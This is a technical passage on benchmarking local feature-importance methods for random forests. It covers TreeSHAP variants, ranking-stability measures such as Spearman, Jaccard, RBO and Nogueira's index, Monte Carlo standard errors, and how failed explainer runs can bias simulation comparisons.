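The calculation described earlier is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which takes a weighted average of both branches at a split on an unknown feature. The interventional version takes the unknown values from a set of background cases and runs each combination through the tree. It takes longer as the background set grows, and its scores depend on the explainer seed if the background cases are chosen at random. The SHAP library uses this version by default if the user supplies background data.

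Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the path-dependent version can give different scores to two trees that make exactly the same predictions. Their example has two features and three possible predictions:

| | *X*<sub>1</sub> below 0 | *X*<sub>1</sub> above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*<sub>2</sub> above 0 | predicts 1 (27% of cases) | predicts 2 (39% of cases) |
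| *X*<sub>2</sub> below 0 | predicts 2.03 (33% of cases) | predicts 2.03 (1% of cases) |

The first tree splits on *X*<sub>2</sub> and then, if *X*<sub>2</sub> is above 0, on *X*<sub>1</sub>. The second splits on *X*<sub>1</sub> and then on *X*<sub>2</sub> in both branches. The variance remaining after the first split is almost the same, 0.160 for the first tree and 0.158 for the second, so a small change in the training data could determine which tree the algorithm builds.

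Take a case in the top left cell, with a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 1.74, so the two scores must add up to −0.74. To calculate them, TreeSHAP needs the expected prediction when only *X*<sub>1</sub> is known. In the first tree, it meets the split on the unknown *X*<sub>2</sub> first and uses the weights for all the cases, 34% below 0 and 66% above. The result is 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.35. In the second tree, it first follows the known *X*<sub>1</sub> to the left. Among the cases there, 55% have *X*<sub>2</sub> below 0, and the result is 0.55 × 2.03 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.57. The order of the splits thus determines whether the calculation takes the dependence between the features into account. The same happens when only *X*<sub>2</sub> is known, with 1.59 for the first tree and 1.40 for the second. The Shapley formula then gives these scores:

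| | *X*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first tree | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The path-dependent version ranks *X*<sub>1</sub> first for one tree and *X*<sub>2</sub> first for the other. The interventional scores depend only on the predictions, so they are the same for both trees. This is a good reason to prefer the interventional version for describing the model's behaviour, even though it can create unrealistic combinations of values.

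A forest can reduce the problem because it is likely to contain trees of both kinds. Averaging the two path-dependent results gives −0.389 and −0.352, which is close to the interventional result. But this depends on a balanced mixture of trees, which a forest with many candidates per split may not have. Researchers can check for the problem in a simulation by computing both versions on the same forest. If the AUROCs differ, they have to report which version they used.

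Both versions can also credit a feature that the tree never tested for that case. If a tree for the AND gate splits on A first, it doesn't check B when A is false. If B is true, it still gets a Shapley value of 1/8, because it would have mattered if A had been true. Campbell and colleagues regard such credit as undesirable in an explanation of one prediction. Their alternative, Eject, stops at the first split on an unknown feature and returns the average outcome of the training cases in that node, so features off the path always score zero.

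In their experiment with 400 features, TreeSHAP sometimes gave large scores to informative features off the case's path, but it gave smaller scores to uninformative ones. They suggest that an informative feature has a similar effect wherever it appears in the forest, whereas the effects of an uninformative feature vary in direction and tend to cancel out. TreeSHAP may therefore separate signal from noise better than a method that follows only the case's path, because it includes the whole forest. That is an advantage under the data target, though Campbell and colleagues see it as a departure from the model's decision. Filom and colleagues show that Eject, like TreeSHAP, can give different feature scores for trees with identical predictions.

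### Separating a forest's failure from an explainer's

The simplest check is to compare the forest's accuracy on held-out cases with the best accuracy anyone could achieve. For a numerical outcome, the highest possible *R*² is the PVE. A forest with an *R*² of 0.08 has learned most of the signal if the PVE is 0.1 and very little if it is 0.8. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best prediction for each case is the more probable answer, so the highest possible accuracy is

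$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(p,\,1-p)\bigr]$$

where *p* is the true probability of a positive outcome, including the effect of any flipped labels.

In the 50-feature design, the formula for this probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{2}{5}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{X_j}{j}-1$$

where *S* is the set of five signal features. Each *X<sub>j</sub>*/*j* lies between 0 and 1, so *z* lies between −1 and 1 and is usually close to 0. Even a perfect model would be right only about 56% of the time. In the version with a numerical outcome, the noise has 100 times the variance of the signal, which limits *R*² to about 0.01. Li and colleagues report that their forests had low accuracy, and that permutation importance improved when they strengthened the signal. With single-case leaves and a numerical outcome, SHAP had an AUROC of 0.33 and even their own out-of-bag measure only 0.52. Such results say more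 about how little a forest can learn from these data than about the relative merits of the measures.

High accuracy is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a forest has learned the signal, because a forest can also predict well from substitutes for the signal features. A second check is to explain an oracle, a model that follows the true formula. LIME and Kernel SHAP can explain the formula directly. TreeSHAP needs a tree, and no tree with a finite number of leaves can match a smooth formula exactly. The experimenter can instead train a forest on a very large sample without noise in the outcome, and confirm that it predicts almost perfectly. Suppose TreeSHAP has an AUROC of 0.95 on this forest and 0.70 on one trained on 300 noisy cases. Of the second forest's 0.30 shortfall from a perfect score, 0.25 then comes from what it failed to learn. The remaining 0.05 comes from the method,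 its definition of importance, or small errors in the large forest.

The near-oracle forest would also help explain why LMDI+ outperforms TreeSHAP in the noisy simulations. If LMDI+ lost its lead on this forest, which makes almost no errors for the refit to correct, then its lead in the noisy simulations would come mainly from the refit.

A third check is to remove all the signal features and train the forest again. Together with the first check, it helps to explain a low AUROC:

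| Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the signal features | Likely cause of a low AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near the maximum | Much lower | The explanation method or its definition of importance |
| Near the maximum | About the same | Noise features that carry the same information |
| Near chance | Near chance | A forest that hasn't learned the signal |

The second row is typical of strongly correlated features, and the third row is typical of XOR problems with few cases. Intermediate results are harder to interpret because a forest may have learned three of six signal features well and missed the others. Removing the signal features one at a time can reveal this, unless two of them are near-duplicates that can replace each other.

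As in other tests that retrain the model, the new forest may rely on different features from the original. In the second row, the original forest may have relied entirely on the signal features, and the new one may use the substitutes only because those features were removed. To check, the experimenter can keep the original forest and shuffle all the signal columns together in the test data. If its accuracy collapses, the original forest was using the signal features, and a method that ranks them low is wrong about that forest.

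## How ranking stability across random seeds is measured

Two random forests trained on the same data with different model seeds can rank features differently for the same patient. To measure how much the rankings differ, a researcher repeats the procedure several times, changing only one source of randomness, and compares the results. The measured stability depends on which source changes and on the method of comparison.

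### Varying one seed at a time

Hwang and colleagues measure the effects of training and of the explanation method separately. In one set of runs, they change only the model seed. In another, they keep one trained model and change only the explainer seed, so that new background cases are drawn. Each set has five runs, which gives ten pairs of rankings for each explained case.

The training data are another source of variation. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, define stability as robustness to both the sampling of the data and the algorithm's randomness. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026), which proposes a criterion for selecting features with random forests, tests the two separately by rerunning the scoring 20 times with new forest seeds and 20 times on random 80% subsamples of the training data.

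| What changes | What stays fixed | What the disagreement measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer seed | Training data, model, test cases | Random sampling in LIME or Kernel SHAP |
| Model seed | Training data, explainer seed, test cases | Retraining |
| Training data | Both seeds, test cases | Sensitivity to the sample |

With a fixed forest and fixed background cases, TreeSHAP is deterministic, so all its instability across seeds comes from retraining. In *The best way to select features?*, Man and Chan (2020) therefore tested a sampling version of SHAP instead. Hwang and colleagues used sampling versions even for forests and XGBoost, to treat all their models alike, so their results on explainer seeds don't apply to TreeSHAP.

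Retraining generally caused more disagreement than new background cases did on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, but less on the two large ones, with about 45,000 cases each. A likely reason is that retrained models become more alike as the training data grow, while a sample of 100 background cases is equally noisy whatever the size of the dataset.

Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on the 569 breast tumours. They explained one neural network 20 times, each time with 50 new background cases, and 11% of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With 200 background cases, that share fell to 4%. When they retrained the network 20 times, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Most of the simulations described so far have a few hundred cases, so retraining probably matters more than the explainer seed there too.

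Kernel SHAP also introduces randomness when it samples feature subsets. Hwang and colleagues could use all 1,024 subsets of ten features, but 16 features have 65,536 subsets, and the explainer seed did not fully control which ones the software sampled. On the German Credit data, which have 16 features, the three most important features for a neural network's prediction differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons even when every training case was used as background data.

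More sampling reduces this kind of noise, and a statistical test can show when there are enough samples. Suppose feature A has an estimated score of 0.10 and feature B has 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.028, so the order could easily be due to chance. With 16 times as many samples, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.007, and if the difference is still 0.03, the order is almost certainly right. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives procedures that keep sampling until the top *K* features are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. "Correct" means they match the order that exact scores would give for the same model. The procedures adjust the test for repeated looks at the data, because checking after every new sample would eventually produce a "significant"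 difference by chance. They don't address retraining, and they can't show whether the top features are signal features.

The choice of test cases can also affect measured stability. In most of their experiments, Caraker and colleagues used a new split into training and test cases for every seed. With 50 XGBoost models on the tumour data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs (37%) had a flip rate above 10%. When they kept the split fixed and changed only the model seed, 102 pairs (23%) did. They conclude that the model accounts for about 63% of the instability, which is 102 divided by 162. But this ratio compares counts of pairs above a threshold, so it doesn't measure the model's share of the variation. The new splits also changed both the training data and the test cases, and separating those two effects would require new training samples with a fixed test set.

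A fixed test set is even more important for local scores. If the split changes, a patient is sometimes a training case and sometimes a test case, and trees behave differently on cases they were trained on. The patient's feature ranking can then change for reasons unrelated to the seed.

### Four measures of agreement

In the earlier five-feature example, where A and B are the signal features, the forest's scores rank the features A, C, B, D, E. Suppose a forest with another model seed ranks them A, B, D, C, E.

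Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *δ<sub>j</sub>* between the two ranks of each feature. For *d* features without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

C moves two places, and B and D move one each, so the squared differences add up to 6. The correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

The top-*k* Jaccard similarity compares the sets of the *k* highest-ranked features, ignoring the order within each set. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, with *k* = 2, the sets {A, C} and {A, B} share one feature out of three, which gives 0.33.

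Rank-biased overlap (RBO) looks at every depth of the two lists and gives more weight to the top. Let *A<sub>ℓ</sub>* be the share of features that the first *ℓ* places of the two lists have in common. Hwang and colleagues use the version

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^dA_d,\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{d}$$

In the example *p* is 0.8, and the overlaps at the five depths are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1. The result is 0.88.

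Nogueira and colleagues correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each of *M* runs selects *k* of the *d* features, and feature *j* appears in a share *p<sub>j</sub>* of the selections, their index is

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j\frac{M}{M-1}\,p_j(1-p_j)}{\frac{k}{d}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)}$$

If we select the top two features from each list, A appears in both selections, B and C appear in one each, and D and E appear in neither. The numerator is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the index is 1 − 0.2/0.24 = 0.17. This index can be computed over any number of runs at once, whereas the other three measures compare two rankings at a time and have to be averaged over pairs.

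The values differ widely for the same two lists, partly because the measures have different values for unrelated rankings:

| Measure | The two lists above | Average for two random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Nogueira's index, top 2 | 0.17 | 0 |

Two random rankings of five features have an average RBO of 0.67, so an RBO of 0.88 indicates less agreement than it seems to. The Jaccard similarity is barely above its chance level, which also depends on the number of features. For the top five of 47 features, the chance level is only about 0.06, so the same Jaccard value is much stronger evidence of stability in a dataset with many features than in one with few.

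None of these measures accounts for which features are known to carry signal. The first list has an AUROC of 5/6 and the second an AUROC of 1, so changing the seed lowered the agreement but also corrected a ranking error.

An explanation that keeps only ten features gives all the others a score of zero, so those features are tied. If the software breaks ties by column order, the tied features can appear in the same order in every run, and a measure that covers the full ranking will overstate stability.

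### Counting the features that five forests select

Liang and colleagues used a simpler measure to compare LMDI+ with other methods. For each of their twelve datasets, they trained five forests on the same data with different model seeds. For each case, they took the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the features from every forest, counted the distinct features across the five selections, and divided by the total number of features. A lower value means more stability.

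If every forest selects the same features, the value is simply the selected share *q*. If each forest selects at random, a feature escapes one forest with probability 1 − *q* and all five with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>5</sup>. The expected value is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

| Share selected by each forest | Same features every time | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
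| 30% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.92 |

When each forest selects 10% of the features, a value of 0.50 is the worst possible result, because it means that no two forests selected the same feature. At 40%, the same value is close to the best. Rescaling makes results comparable across selection levels. For example, a value of 0.20 at the 10% level is (0.41 − 0.20)/(0.41 − 0.10), or about two thirds, of the way from random selection to perfect stability. The value also depends on the number of forests, since 20 forests each selecting 10% of the features at random would together select 88% of them.

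The count of distinct selected features does not reflect how often each feature is selected. If four forests select A and B and the fifth selects C and D, the count is four. It is also four if the five forests select AB, AC, AD, AB and AC. But the average Jaccard similarity between forests is 0.60 in the first example and 0.47 in the second. By this count, a single unusual forest can therefore make a method look as unstable as one that changes its selection almost every time.

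Liang and colleagues found that LMDI+ selected the fewest different features, with samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases. They again summarise the twelve datasets by each method's average rank. The results for forests with at least five cases per leaf and for gradient boosting were:

| Method | Forest, top 10% | Forest, top 20% | Boosting, top 10% | Boosting, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDI+ | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
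| TreeSHAP | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| LIME | 2.92 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Local MDI | 3.58 | 3.25 | – | – |

LMDI+ leads almost everywhere, but average ranks don't show by how much. LIME's own sampling adds to the variation from retraining, a disadvantage TreeSHAP doesn't share. Explaining one forest five times with LIME would show how much variation the sampling adds.

Without its three additions, LMDI+ had an average rank of 3.08 at the 10% level. Adding the out-of-bag cases improved this to 2.75, then adding the raw features improved it to 1.33, and adding the regularised refit improved it to 1.17. The raw features account for most of the gain in stability. This makes sense because the splits change with the model seed, but the raw columns are the same in every forest.

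Some of this stability could be an artifact of where a raw feature has its zero, which affects LMDI+ scores. If the refit gives construction year a coefficient of 0.001, an uncentred year column adds about 1.99 to the feature's score for every house built around 1990, while a difference of 20 years changes the score by only 0.02. The year will then rank highly for nearly every house and every seed. Repeating the experiment with centred columns would show whether this affects the comparison.

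### How the choice of measure can reverse a comparison

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea. Their data had 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 43 of them yes-or-no indicators for attributes such as destination country. For each model, they compared all 190 pairs of global SHAP rankings from 20 runs.

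Logistic regression ranked all 47 features most consistently, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for random forests and gradient boosting. But the two tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, compared with 0.38 for a small neural network.

Balfaqih and Arief attribute the reversal to the many features with almost no importance, whose order in the tree ensembles is mostly noise. A calculation shows that this effect can be strong. If two rankings of 47 features agree on the order of the top five but order the other 42 at random, their expected Spearman correlation is only 0.29. If instead the top ten are in random order and the other 37 stay in place, the expected correlation is 0.99, but the top-five Jaccard similarity averages just 0.35. A user who reads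 only the top five features would much prefer the first pair of rankings, despite its lower correlation.

Comparisons between different models have the same problem. The full rankings of the six models had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, mainly because the models agreed on which features barely mattered, but the average Jaccard similarity of their five top-ranked features was 0.44.

The freight results don't isolate the effect of the model seed, because each run also used a new split of the data. They concern global rankings, so they can't show that the top features for a single shipment are equally stable. The difference between 0.80 and 0.76 is small compared with the variation between pairs of runs (standard deviation 0.17 for boosting and 0.13 for forests).

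The result of a stability comparison can also depend on how many top features it includes. In *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, the proposed criterion produced a more consistent group of leading features than other criteria did, but its single best feature was no more consistent. Comparing only the top-ranked feature would have missed the improvement.

In a simulation, the number of signal features is a natural choice for how many top-ranked features to compare across seeds. With six signal features, a correct top six contains all of them and no noise features. Spearman's correlation is less suitable when most features are noise, because it compares the full ranking and irrelevant features have no correct order.

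### Distances and random baselines

Some studies compare the scores themselves instead of the ranks, usually with the Euclidean (ℓ<sub>2</sub>) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two sets of scores. If two features score 0.03 and 0.02 in one run and 0.02 and 0.03 in the next, their order reverses but the distance is only 0.014.

To judge whether such differences are large, Hwang and colleagues compare them with random baselines. For distances, they divide a fixed total importance *T* at random among *d* features, with an average share *c* going to the top *r* features. The expected squared distance between two such random explanations is

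$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{c^2}{r}-\frac{(1-c)^2}{d-r}\right)$$

where a larger κ keeps the random explanations closer to their average. They try several values of *c* and κ and use the lowest result as the threshold. For ten features, with *T* = 0.4, *r* = 3, *c* = 0.8 and κ = 15, the formula gives 0.0156, so the threshold is its square root, 0.125.

The baseline for rankings is the average distance between two rankings drawn from a Mallows model, in which rankings are less likely the further they are from a central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of feature pairs in the opposite order from the central ranking. With *q* = 0.3, a ranking with one reversed pair is 0.3 times as likely as the central ranking, and one with two reversed pairs is 0.09 times as likely. The threshold is the lowest average distance for *q*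 between 0.3 and 0.5.

Euclidean distance and top-three Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) gave very different results in Hwang and colleagues' main experiments. The share of comparisons with a Euclidean distance above the threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model. For an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network for tables, the share with a Jaccard distance above the threshold was 24% to 30% on three datasets and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Hwang and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distances can hide substantial changes in the ranking.

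The conclusion is right, but the baselines exaggerate the contrast. If the absolute values of a case's scores add up to 0.05 in both runs, the distance between the two sets of scores can't exceed 0.10, so it stays below the threshold of 0.125 even if every score changes completely. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit are positive cases, so many of the predicted probabilities and their scores are probably this small.

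By contrast, the German Credit threshold for rankings is so low that any change in the top three features exceeds it. The threshold is 0.298, but two sets of three features that differ by one feature have a Jaccard distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, the smallest possible nonzero distance. Random rankings from the baseline often exceed the threshold too. With *q* = 0.3, a ranking has the central ranking's top three about 62% of the time. Two independent rankings then have the same top three about 43% of the time, including when both make the same substitution, so they differ about 57% of the time. Hwang and colleagues observed a lower rate, 24% to 49%, for the FT-Transformer. These percentages are best read as how often the top three changed.

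Even read that way, the rates of disagreement are high enough to matter. On Give Me Some Credit, even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, compared with only 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on the smaller Diabetes data. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 cases lowered the rate of changes in the top three features on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%.

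The loan applicant described earlier, whose two lists of top features had nothing in common, was an extreme case. All ten pairs of runs had different top threes for this applicant. For the median German Credit applicant, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. The model gave the first applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and on Give Me Some Credit, several models had explanations that were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

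### Stable rankings can be wrong

A method can rank features consistently across seeds without ranking them accurately. For example, a method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable by every measure of ranking agreement, but its AUROC would be no better than chance if the experimenter picked the signal features at random. Low stability shows that a single ranking is unreliable, because conflicting rankings can't all be right about the same data.

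Man and Chan's less artificial simulation has 10 informative features that determine the outcome, 10 redundant features that are linear combinations of them, and 20 noise features. Man and Chan explained a random forest 100 times, using a new random seed for the explainer each time. When the outcome was numerical, MDA, LIME and SHAP all ranked the same redundant feature first in all 100 repetitions. When the outcome was yes-or-no, LIME ranked one redundant feature first every time, while SHAP ranked a different one first about 80 times. A redundant feature counts as noise under the data target, but it may still be the right answer under the model target, because trees are likely to split on a feature that combines several informative ones.

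Stability also doesn't imply that two methods agree. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, trained random forests on matches from Europe's top leagues and used TreeSHAP to explain predictions for 17 university matches. Across five seeds, the global rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.988. They were also compared with rankings from a second importance measure, which moves one feature at a time towards a value one standard deviation from its league average. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.420 for the university matches, compared with 0.932 for the professional leagues. At least one of the university rankings must therefore be a poor guide to what the other is meant to measure, and repeating TreeSHAP with more seeds would not have revealed this.

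A change that makes a method more stable can also make it less accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's explanations varied much less between runs when the background cases were replaced with the centres of K-Means clusters. They then compared these explanations with ones that used the full training data as background. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the K-Means explanations were about three to eight times as far from this reference as explanations with randomly chosen background cases, and 78% to 90% of them had a different top three.

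The result for a single decision tree is the clearest because the model was the same in every comparison and Kernel SHAP could use every subset of the ten features. The top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random background cases, and 16% with Compress Then Explain, a method that selects background cases to resemble the whole dataset. Ranking the three methods by stability between runs would therefore have put K-Means, the least accurate, first.

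Clustering can distort the background. If one borrower in five in a cluster has missed a payment, the average number of missed payments might be 0.2. The software rounds this to the nearest value in the data, which is 0, so the missed payments disappear from that part of the background. A tree that splits on whether a borrower has missed a payment will then have a different average prediction. Hwang and colleagues point out that a compressed background defines a different target, so the scores aren't necessarily miscalculated. But a user who wants importance relative to all borrowers will consistently get the wrong answer. The freight study used 25 K-Means centres as its background, so its stable top fives need to be checked for this distortion.

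### Plotting stability against signal recovery

With simulated data, researchers can measure both the stability and the correctness of the same rankings. Liang and colleagues tested signal recovery on simulated outcomes but stability on real ones, so it is unclear whether the features that LMDI+ selected consistently were true signal features.

A better design would train several forests with different model seeds on each simulated dataset and explain the same held-out cases with every method. For each method, the experimenter would calculate the average AUROC over runs and cases, and Nogueira's index for the top *k* features of each case, where *k* is the number of signal features. Plotting AUROC against the index would give one point for each method and dataset. All methods would explain the same forests, so differences between methods on the same dataset would come from the explanations.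 Repeating the stochastic methods on one fixed forest would show how much of their instability comes from the explainer seed.

If every run ranks all the signal features above all the noise features, the top *k* is always the set of signal features, so it is perfectly stable. The converse doesn't hold, because the top *k* can be the same in every run and still include noise features.

A comparison of stability alone can favour the less accurate method. Suppose six of 20 features are signal features. Method X always selects the same three signal features and the same three noise features. Method Y always selects five of the six signal features and one noise feature, but the signal feature it misses and the noise feature it selects vary at random. The index is 1 for X and averages about 0.58 for Y, although only half of the features X selects are signal features, compared with five sixths for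 Y.

More runs would help Y but not X. Over many seeds, Y selects each signal feature 83% of the time and each noise feature 7% of the time, so counting the selections identifies all six signal features. X makes the same three mistakes with every seed. A researcher could therefore use the plot to decide what to do next. A method with high recovery and low stability needs averaging over seeds, while one with high stability and low recovery needs a better model or a different definition of importance.

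With a global answer key, a method that gave every patient the same ranking could score perfectly on both axes. Measuring how much the rankings differ between patients would identify such a method.

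## Repetitions, failed runs and the choice of test functions

Any plot of signal recovery against stability shows averages over a limited number of runs, so one method can come out ahead of another by chance. The averages can also mislead if a method's runs fail on the hardest problems, or if the experimenter chooses formulas that suit that method.

### What counts as one repetition

A repetition is one pass through the whole simulation. In the signal-recovery simulations of Liang and colleagues, each repetition starts with choosing the signal features and ends with averaging each method's AUROCs over the test cases, which gives one number per method.

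The average over repetitions describes a class of problems, such as sums of five columns from a table of house sales, when each repetition uses new data, new signal features and a new model. Retraining the forest on a single dataset gives an average that describes only that dataset. A noise feature that happens to fit the outcomes in one sample can rank first in all 100 retrained forests and near the bottom in the next sample.

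Katakam used four seeds, each with a new dataset and a new neural network. The rank correlations with the answer key had standard deviations of 0.027 to 0.061 on the linear task, but only 0.003 to 0.010 on the two nonlinear tasks. This is probably because the linear task has random weights, whereas the nonlinear formulas are fixed. The small spread therefore shows that the results are reliable for those two formulas, but not that they generalize to other nonlinear problems.

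Test cases from the same run share a model, so they are not separate repetitions. With *R* runs and *m* test cases in each, the standard error of the average AUROC is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{case}}^2}{m}\right)}$$

where *σ*<sub>run</sub> is the spread between runs and *σ*<sub>case</sub> is the spread between cases within a run. Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.10, and there are 30 runs with 100 cases each. The standard error is 0.0093. Treating the 3,000 cases as independent would give 0.0020, which is far too small. Using only 20 cases per run would raise the correct figure just slightly, to 0.0100, so extra computing time is better spent on more runs.

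Pairs of seeds have a similar problem. Twenty runs give 190 pairs, but each run appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model affects 19 comparisons. The 190 pairs contain as much information as 10 to 190 independent ones, depending on how strongly pairs that share a run are correlated. In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, for example, gradient boosting's small lead over random forests in top-five similarity could be between 0.6 and 2.6 standard errors, if the two sets of runs were independent. A better estimate of the standard error comes from leaving out one run at a time, with its 19 pairs, and measuring how much the average changes.

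### Monte Carlo error and paired comparisons

Statisticians call the error that comes from a limited number of runs Monte Carlo error. If the AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of an average over 30 runs is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{30}}=0.009$$

With 30 runs and a standard deviation of 0.05, an average of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.82. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, or 120. To reach a chosen standard error, an experimenter can estimate the standard deviation from a few trial runs, divide it by the target and square the result. A target of 0.005 requires (0.05/0.005)<sup>2</sup> = 100 runs.

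Few researchers do this calculation. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed 100 articles with simulations from a medical statistics journal. Ninety-three did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors, and only four of the 87 that reported the number of runs justified it. Liang and colleagues do better in this respect, since their plots show error bars of one standard error.

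Separate error bars for each method can still hide a consistent difference, because some runs are harder than others for every method. If a signal feature has a close lookalike among the noise features, LMDI+ and TreeSHAP will probably both do worse. The experimenter should therefore run both methods on the same models, subtract one AUROC from the other in each run, and analyse the differences. If *r* is the correlation between the two methods' results across runs, the standard deviation of the difference is

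$$s_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B}$$

If both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their paired differences is 0.032, and the standard error of the mean difference over 30 runs is 0.006. With separate runs for each method, the standard error would be 0.013. An average lead of 0.02 is therefore 3.5 standard errors with pairing and only 1.5 without it. An unpaired comparison would need 150 runs per method for the same precision.

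Pairing can't make a small lead significant when there are very few runs. On the linear task, Katakam reports that AGOP-IxG leads LIME by 0.707 to 0.696, with standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.041 over the four seeds. Even if the two methods' results were perfectly correlated across seeds, the lead of 0.011 would be only 1.6 standard errors. With four runs, a difference has to exceed 3.2 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. On the interaction task, AGOP-IxG leads SHAP by 0.068, which is more than 20 standard errors even without pairing. Katakam leaves formal significance tests to future work.

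### Planning the simulation

Morris and colleagues recommend planning a simulation under five headings: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures (ADEMP). An estimand is the quantity that a method should estimate. In tests of local importance, it might be a global list of signal features, a separate list for each case or a set of exact Shapley values.

Methods can disagree because they have different estimands. Morris and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome. A logistic regression that adjusts for the patients' characteristics estimates a different odds ratio from one that doesn't, so their average results differ even if neither is biased. The comparison between TreeSHAP and LocalLSSFind has the same problem. An experimenter who writes down the estimand first can see which methods were designed for it.

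Morris and colleagues also prefer varying the conditions in combination to changing one at a time from a base case. With the interaction formula and a numerical outcome, for example, LMDI+ had a clear lead only at a low PVE. An experimenter who varied the formula only at a PVE of 0.1, and the PVE only with the linear formula, would have missed this.

### Explanation methods that don't finish

An older benchmark shows how failed runs can distort a comparison. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) randomly generated 2,000 formulas and used each as the model to explain. A formula might be the sum of a feature, an exponential and the logarithm of a product. Because the formulas are sums, explanations can be checked against each term's contribution to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer discarded 16 formulas that produced invalid numbers.

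SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the models, partial dependence plots for 82%, MAPLE (which fits local linear models with weights from a forest) for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. MAPLE and SHAPR failed when they ran out of time or memory. The other three failed because they sometimes evaluated the formula at feature values where it had no valid output, such as values that put a negative number inside a logarithm.

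Carmichael and Scheirer found that, among models with many features, LIME's runs finished only for the simpler ones. LIME's average therefore came from easier problems than SHAP's did, which made its explanations appear to improve as the number of features grew.

An example shows how much the treatment of failed runs can matter. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard problems. Method A has an AUROC of 0.90 on the easy problems and 0.60 on the hard ones, and it always finishes. Method B has AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.55, but finishes only ten of the hard problems.

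| Treatment of a failure | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop B's result and keep A's | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Drop the problem for both methods | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Give B the score of a random ranking, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

B is worse on both kinds of problem, but it has the better average if the experimenter drops only B's failed runs. Dropping those problems for every method restores the correct ranking, but the averages then cover an easier set of problems than the experimenter intended to study.

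*Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23% mentioned missing results or failed runs. Among those that explained how they handled them, the most common choice was to drop only the failed method's result. The paper also reanalysed a comparison of methods for combining medical or psychological studies. In one condition, at least one method failed in 79% of runs. Dropping those runs for every method raised the false-positive rate of a method that never failed from about 2% to about 7%, because the remaining runs were unusual.

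They recommend reporting the number of failures for each method and condition, even if it is zero, choosing a way to handle failures that fits the aim, and checking whether handling them differently changes the conclusion. For feature rankings, scoring a failure as 0.5 is a sensible main choice because a user whose method fails has no ranking. If the user would switch to TreeSHAP instead, the experimenter can substitute TreeSHAP's score, but the average then describes the two methods combined. If a method failed only because it ran out of time, the experimenter should first rerun it with more time.

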